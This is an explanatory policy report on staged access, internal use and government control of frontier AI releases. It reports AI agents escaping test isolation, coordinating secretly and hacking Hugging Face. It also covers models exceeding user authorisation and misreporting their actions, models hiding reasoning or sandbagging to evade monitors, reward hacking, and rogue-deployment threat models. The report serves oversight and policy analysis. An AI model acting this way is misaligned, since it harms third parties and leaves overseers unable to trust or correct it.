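*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between a defender and an attacker mathematically. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker only has to detect the flaw and build an attack. Each player attempts one step per round, and a better AI model raises the chance that a step succeeds, except for shipping, which always succeeds.

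Suppose each of the other steps has a 25% chance of success with the old AI model and a 50% chance with the new one. The table shows the average time each side takes, calculated from the paper's rules for a single flaw.

| Who has the new model? | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has a working attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Everyone | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |
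| Only the defender | 7 rounds | 8 rounds |

Giving the new model to everyone makes both sides faster, but the attacker still wins on average. Defenders get ahead only if they have early access, and even then the attacker will often get lucky or study the patch before users install it. The paper concludes that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and that better models for everyone may not help defenders at all.

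The result explains well why staging can work, but it doesn't show that Glasswing worked. Landolt and colleagues estimated what each side can do by asking a panel of language models. Their calculation also covers only a few flaws at a time, because it grows exponentially with the number of flaws, so it can't represent a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks whether defenders will use their time well, a question this model leaves out. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs only one for a breach. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

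Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. Full liability gives the bank the strongest reason to look for flaws, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software soon will hurry to strike first. The bank can then spend more on extra defence than that defence saves in expected harm. The attacker can't hurry while it has no access, so a longer head start justifies the same liability or more. In the main case Gans studies, where the bank's exposure to attack is low at the start, a long enough head start makes full liability the best choice.

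While only defenders have access, everyone else goes without a useful model. In a made-up example, suppose that releasing a model today would cause 100 units of expected damage, that repairs halve this every three months, and that each three-month delay deprives the public of 20 units of benefit. The first delay prevents 50 units of damage and the second prevents 25, so both are worthwhile. A third would prevent only 12.5, so the company should release the model after six months.

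If each delay caused a loss of 60 units instead, the company should release the model immediately. It should withhold the model if repairs could never remove most of the damage and the remaining damage exceeded the public's total gain. In Gans's model, too, immediate release, staged access or withholding can be the best choice. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a shorter head start and weaker liability.

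Gans also finds that when AI makes both attackers and defenders better at searching for flaws, staged access is the best choice in more situations. The head start need not be longer, though, because defenders also find their own flaws faster.

Liability can change what a bank does because a bank has money, staff and control of its software. An unpaid maintainer who receives 50 reports can't read them any faster under the threat of damages, and might reasonably give up the project. For open-source software, paying people to check and repair flaws would probably achieve more than liability.

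### Which defenders have to wait?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting models doesn't stop attackers from getting capable ones but does stop defenders outside the chosen group from scanning their own code. It says "the little guy tends to lose" when someone other than the market decides who gets access. CEPA, a policy centre, similarly warns that premature regulation could delay defenders' access to the best models.

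Glasswing launched with only one bank, JPMorgan Chase, among its partners, and by June about 200 organisations had joined or been invited. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need the most advanced cyber tools. Most of those outside Glasswing don't need access to benefit, because when Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a strong reason to start with companies whose software millions of people use.

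Limited access helps much less with software that few people use. In their April essay, Schneier and Lie worried about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Mythos Preview was probably trained on less of the software used in these fields, so an outsider without specialist knowledge may find few flaws with it. An attacker with that knowledge could still use the model to find them. Schneier and Lie recommended giving access to academic researchers and specialists in these fields as well as large companies. Anthropic's June expansion partly did this by adding healthcare, power and water.

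The two think tanks are right that restrictions have drawbacks for defenders, but opening a model to everyone would give it to attackers on the same day. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes a middle way in which governments help defenders, such as critical infrastructure operators, get stronger AI tools while access for others stays limited.

Some people think open-weight models are the better option for defenders who can't get into such a programme. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that what stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, since a ransomware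 gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence about what a hospital could do with the same model.

### Biology has no patches

If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, giving it to biologists four to seven months early would be too short a lead, even if they knew which virus to prepare for. They can't repair the human body, and the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, which people have to develop, test, manufacture and give to millions of people. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months to go from a published virus genome to its first authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast.

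Some defences can improve more quickly. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and experts with early access to a model could test whether it helps people get around the screening. The companies could then update their checks. This protects the public only if nearly all suppliers take part, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't.

Toner's other suggestions, which don't depend on knowing the virus in advance, are to stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks earlier, and invest in antiviral drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Governments could take most of these steps without using the new model, so what they need from its developer is an early and credible warning about what it can do.

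Limited access is therefore a weaker argument for releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities than for releasing one that finds software flaws. Giving defenders the model a few months early would remove little of the danger, so a developer has more reason to keep those abilities from most users even after the early-access period ends. But if Toner is right about how quickly abilities become cheaper to copy, withholding them will only delay their spread. She thinks the buffer for helping novices make known viruses has already begun.

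## What risks arise while a model is used only inside the company?

When a company decides not to release a model, the weights are still on its servers, staff may use the model every day, and the company may use it to run automated agents that can read and change the company's own code. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that focus on testing a model just before its release.

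Before a company releases a model, someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent could also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, perhaps while the company is still training it. Testing before release suits cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them, but METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which can harm the public before they are sold. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff start using a model widely.

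Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a long report for Apollo Research. They expected the problem to grow because AI research is some of the most valuable work a strong model can do for its developer. A company that uses its best model to build the next one may pull ahead of its rivals, and then has little reason to sell them the model it used.

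### Theft, sabotage and faster research

Unreleased models are a target for theft because a model is already months old by the time it is released. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a government trying to overtake American companies would have to steal their internal models. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from a first that is enough to stop hobby hackers to a fifth that should withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level.

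That was in 2025, and Google may have improved its security since. But people had already got into AI companies' systems with much less effort than a government could make. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither incident involved stolen weights, which would have been much worse. Even if a company stops using a dangerous model, the stored weights are still worth stealing.

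An intruder could also tamper with an internal model. If that model writes code or training data for its successor, the successor may inherit the fault. A model could also pass on a fault that no intruder caused. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A company that unknowingly used one for AI research would be relying on it to help build, and perhaps check, later models.

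Faster research leaves less time to notice such problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. The research itself may have sped up by less. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and the model quadruples the speed of the rest, the whole project goes 1.6 times as fast. Even then, a safety team that still needs the same number of weeks to examine each model will fall behind.

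On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei urged Congress to make AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also said Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Delaying the start of training addresses dangers that would remain if a company delayed only the model's release.

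The remaining worry is about the people in charge of the model. METR doubted that society would want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. Stix and colleagues feared that a company could gain enough power to disrupt democratic government before outsiders noticed. Neither gives an example, so the argument depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will become and how much of it one company will keep to itself. There is much better evidence about agents that act against their developer's intentions.

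### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model called Internal Model 1.

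| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of the unusual activity |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation; the company later rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
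| 8 July | Agents regain contact with one another and with the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference |
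| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

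Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an already announced model, also took part in the attack to a lesser extent. The danger therefore came from the test conditions as well as the strength of the secret model.

The choice of tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. Many already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had wrongly inferred that OpenAI's marking software would require more, and their break-in did not improve their scores.

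OpenAI first described the stronger model as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that it was a research prototype never intended for release, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied to it. The incident also happened before what most people would call internal deployment, since the agents were taking a test, not doing the company's work. This supports METR's view that precautions have to start during development.

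### How OpenAI and the public found out

An alert led OpenAI to the agents 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the meantime. The team that noticed odd behaviour in late May had information that the leaders of the July investigation lacked. When the security team rebuilt the affected system, it wiped the message board without understanding what the board was for.

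Hugging Face had told the public about the attack three days before OpenAI's alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI then quickly disclosed its role, within about a day. But most of what the public knows about May and June came out in August and comes from OpenAI.

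OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could describe how the agents behaved during the attack, but they couldn't examine the missed warnings, which fell outside that period.

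METR has since said that for an investigation to be thorough, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could then test OpenAI's explanation that training agents to work in teams led some of them to communicate when they weren't supposed to.

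Dozens of members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about security incidents at both companies. Both replied, but neither gave as much information as the members had asked for, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

### Could agents keep running without permission?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any human knowing or approving. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

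METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it robust against the company's attempts to find and shut it down. It expected this to get substantially harder to prevent within months. The July incident fits the forecast fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without permission, and some gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI could still stop them once it knew. They were also running inside tests that OpenAI had started, so they hadn't yet managed to keep running on their own.

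METR acknowledges that it depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and companies could remove private information from the report. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. This doesn't make the main finding wrong, but the published report is probably somewhat more favorable to the companies than what METR saw.

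### The warnings of November 2026

Many of the OpenAI and Anthropic insiders whom Mills interviewed for Axios in November doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Mills's sources gave two technical reasons: more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people checking it.

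OpenAI's own investigation supports the first claim, finding that attempts to probe the test environment became more common over a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. The second claim rests on anonymous sources, but it matters more. In July, the agents were often frank in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Software that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm, and OpenAI has since put much more computing power into such monitoring. If newer models do write cover stories, this monitoring, which is OpenAI's main remedy, will work less well on the models where it is most needed.

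An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold a model back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed some pre-training to improve security.

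Neither company disputed that its internal models were hard to control. OpenAI's reply covered only releases, although by August the company had also promised stricter requirements throughout a model's development. Neither reply directly addressed employees' fear that executives would put profit before safety.

Some people at the companies would prefer to keep the strongest models inside and let outsiders benefit through specific products for business, science or mathematics. This would give the public far fewer chances to misuse a model, but researchers warned that internal testing and use also carry risks, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. After the Axios article, Democratic politicians called for faster action. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the next year "absolutely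 indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

Companies don't consistently publish the date when staff first used a model, so outsiders have to estimate from other dates how long staff had it before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, so the gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

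Staff may start using a model before its training ends. Anthropic's employees widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of tests for dangerous behaviour. For models that companies eventually release, internal use probably starts two to nine months before release, typically. This estimate doesn't apply to Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never planned to release.

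A lead in months can be converted into a rough estimate of how much better the internal model is. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year. The lead in points is roughly that yearly gain multiplied by the lead in years.

| Delay before release | Lead at 14 points a year | Lead at 28 points a year |
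|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 21 points |

If AI doubled the pace of AI research, the capability gap between the models a company's staff use and those the public can buy would double, even if the company kept its usual six-month delay before release. To keep the gap at seven points, the company would have to release each model after three months, even though it would have more to test.

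The table compares a company's internal model with its own public one. The best model the public can use may come from a rival, and Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the public's disadvantage is smaller than any one company's delay suggests. An index averages many skills, though, and a research model could be years ahead in mathematics but hardly ahead in writing. OpenAI's perplexity figures also suggest that pre-training will bring further large gains.

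Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether the lead would become permanent. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models capable of speeding up AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

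Interviewees who expected secrecy mostly mentioned the advantage over competitors. Ten interviewees also pointed out that a company has to divide its chips between customers and its own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, and a company that believed this would rather use the chips than rent them out. The strongest argument against expecting secrecy was that the companies need money. A startup founder said they have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

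A company could keep its best model internal and sell a smaller model distilled from it. One PhD student expected this, partly because rivals could then copy only the weaker model. The public would get regular releases and might not realise how far these lagged behind the internal model.

The interviews aren't a representative survey. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They also did the interviews before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which probably would have made secrecy seem more likely to some interviewees.

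### What should companies disclose about internal use?

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 things for developers to report about any model that does important work on the company's research or systems, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers only models available exclusively to their developer. The broader definition is more useful here because it would include GPT-5.6 Sol.

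The table sets out the proposals with the main benefit and risk that apply to each.

| What the company would report | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | |
| How its internal models are related to its public ones | Hints at what safety training they had | Rivals may learn about a new model early |
| Scores on tests of coding and AI research | Reveals sudden jumps in ability | The tests are expensive and hard to run well |
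| Share of computing power used by internal models | Shows how fast the company is automating research | Rivals may speed up in response |
| Areas where internal models are much stronger | Warns of dangers such as better hacking | Reveals the company's progress |
| **Usage** | | |
| Tasks the models do | Shows whether they help to train their successors | Rivals may copy new uses |
| How long they work without human direction | Indicates how large an accident could get | May attract critics and regulators |
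| Share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews, and how | Shows how closely people check the work | May attract critics and regulators |
| **Safety measures** | | |
| Safeguards in place | Lets outside experts look for weaknesses | May help attackers or a misbehaving model |
| How the company has tried to defeat them | Shows whether they are likely to work | May expose unrepaired weaknesses |
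| Results of tests for misbehaviour and hidden reasoning | Shows whether the safeguards match the danger | Bad results harm the company's reputation |
| **Governance** | | |
| Forbidden uses | Shows which dangers the company has considered | Firms may excuse weak rules by citing weaker rivals |
| Rules for staff and ways to report problems | Helps employees raise concerns | May reveal missing protections |
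| Behaviours it watches for and planned responses | Shows whether it is ready for an incident | May reveal poor preparation |
| How and when it reviews its practices | Shows whether the rules keep up with the models | Firms may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose |
| Who has access | Helps outsiders judge insider threats and concentrated power | Reveals sensitive details about staff access |

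Most of these risks come from public disclosure, so Charnock and colleagues would give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted testers such as METR. If a company is unwilling to report everything, they would have it start with four items: the behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, where its internal models are much stronger than its released ones, its safeguards, and how much expert review its work on training systems gets.

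Under one proposal, companies would issue a new report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. That schedule alone isn't enough. In the July incident, agents first exchanged messages on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face 60 days later, so the whole episode could have fallen between two reports. Companies would also need to report serious incidents as they happen, which some laws already require.

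A report can also be wrong even when the company is honest. In early July, OpenAI's security leaders didn't know about the message board, so an honest report based on what they knew would have left it out. Charnock and colleagues reasonably think companies have little incentive to lie deliberately, because regulators could later use the written record against them, but that doesn't prevent honest omissions. Outside testers can find things a company has missed. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

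### Isn't it still safer to keep a model inside?

Far fewer people can misuse a model that only employees can use. Suppose one person in a million would use it for a serious attack. Among 100 million customers there would be about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing one. The company can also check its employees' backgrounds, record what they do and limit who can access the weights.

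This is a good reply for misuse, and METR agrees that precautions before release can prevent many harms by outsiders. Release wouldn't remove the internal dangers either, because the company would keep using the model. If OpenAI had released Internal Model 1, many more people could have run the same kind of agents, some of them on purpose. Because OpenAI hadn't released the model, it could deactivate and encrypt it and cut off its own researchers' access.

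The number of people is a poor guide to the other risks, though, because a thief needs only one way in and the July attack needed no malicious employee. The agents in that attack had weaker safeguards and better access to OpenAI's systems than a customer's agents would have had. Security also has to be tight in practice. Delaney and Acharya consider RAND's highest security level too expensive for any single company, and strict isolation slows research, so a company in a close race will be tempted to settle for less.

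Fewer people can find a model's faults when a company keeps it internal for a long time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that companies often fix a public model after users expose a problem, but internal use doesn't create that pressure. A company that withholds a model for safety should therefore test it before staff use it widely, and let outsiders examine the model and the systems around it. Stix and colleagues also propose a board to oversee internal use, and emergency plans agreed with the government in case the other precautions fail.

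## Who decides when a model is released, and to whom?

Usually the company that built the model decides. The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. But each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Governments have mostly required companies to explain these decisions, although in June 2026 the US government also restricted who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

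### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

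In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system, given only a goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

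OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the company worried that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

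OpenAI released Astra two days later. The Critical rating delayed the release but didn't prevent it, because the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model once it considers the safeguards good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two main reasons for thinking they were. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

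These are large improvements, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also screens requests and looks for suspicious accounts, so the real risk should be lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The framework lets OpenAI judge what "sufficiently" means.

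OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which counted against releasing it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught. OpenAI gave more weight to its finding that Astra broke rules less often. That may have been the right choice, but the company weighing the two findings also stood to earn money from Astra.

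### Different versions for different customers

OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, and then to paying customers. The public version can review code and fix flaws, but it refuses to write even a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

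OpenAI's test results for the previous generation show how much such restrictions can change. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often three versions responded to requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login system.

| Version | Who could use it | Requests it responded to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2% |
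| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved defenders doing advanced research | 95% |

Daybreak Blue switched off the filters around Sol, but Sol still refused almost all of these requests. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. Blue was meant for work such as investigating a break-in, so the 2% figure doesn't make it useless, but a defender who needed to prove that a flaw was dangerous would have gained very little from it.

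Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable for any customer and the less restricted Claude Mythos for vetted customers. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that Anthropic released new versions of both in September, days before OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic released new versions of both again in November.

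The two names show customers which safeguards they are getting. Anthropic can also loosen the rules for a trusted group without changing them for everyone. Both companies still decide who counts as trusted. They know more than anyone else about how people use their models, but they also want to sell those models, and a big customer may find it easier to get approval than a small hospital.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

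OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't, because of the model's behaviour, not a new dangerous ability. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what its user had authorised without checking first, and that in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

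This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety checks can stop a release, since the company gave up a launch around the time of its annual developer conference. But its losses were limited, because it could keep selling the previous Astra and also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical in cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up work on new AI. OpenAI held back a model that behaved badly, then released one with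 a higher danger rating. That can make sense, because a capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't. But it means OpenAI's releases can't be predicted from the ratings alone.

### The requirements of 18 November

The day after it launched GPT-6.2, OpenAI published new requirements that apply well before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company trains and tests the model in isolated systems with no live internet access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases.

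This partly answers METR's objection that safety policies concentrate on the moment before release. OpenAI had a recent reason to check models earlier. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a badly configured network service to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, which took OpenAI 54 days in the summer.

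The requirements also leave the decisions inside the company. OpenAI writes that its safety advisers "may" review these decisions and that the board's safety committee may oversee them, but it does not promise that either group will look at every model.

Outsiders will see more of the evidence than before. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

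Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements break a promise. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees, but these evaluators get less. They will advise and report, while OpenAI will still decide what it releases.

### What the US government did in June 2026

American officials became much more interested in release decisions after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks accepted that there was some truth in the warning.

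On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary review in which companies could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict the review should be and whether to make it compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

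The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within days, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies can sell abroad, to ban foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline for everyone, probably because an AI company can't easily check every user's nationality.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says that Anthropic had worked with the government to look for security flaws in Fable, and that officials didn't object when the company announced the release. If so, the voluntary review didn't protect Anthropic from a compulsory order a few days later.

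When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

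OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. It called its decision voluntary but said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

Neither restriction lasted long. By August, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol in a standard version and a less restricted one for defenders. Talks about bringing back Fable were still underway in late June, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by early September. The order kept models of this kind off the market for less than three months.

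The voluntary review took longer to settle. Officials briefed some companies on a framework in early August, but Axios reported that the framework didn't define important terms such as "state of the art". Companies also didn't know how long a review would take or who would see their models. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls under the accord.

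### Was the government right to step in?

A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. This concern is reasonable because intelligence agencies may know about foreign hackers or weak points in power and water systems that an AI company doesn't. A company also loses money each week it waits, which gives it a reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

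But officials seem to have controlled access more tightly for Sol than for Astra, the more dangerous model. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical because, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found parts of an attack but never produced a working one. In September, OpenAI chose Astra's first users from its own Daybreak programme, although it had rated that model Critical. Astra did have stronger safeguards, and the government had reviewed it before release.

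Critics objected most strongly to the lack of rules. Companies had no published standard to meet and no way to appeal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who said that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it an informal regime without consistent rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, said that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out".

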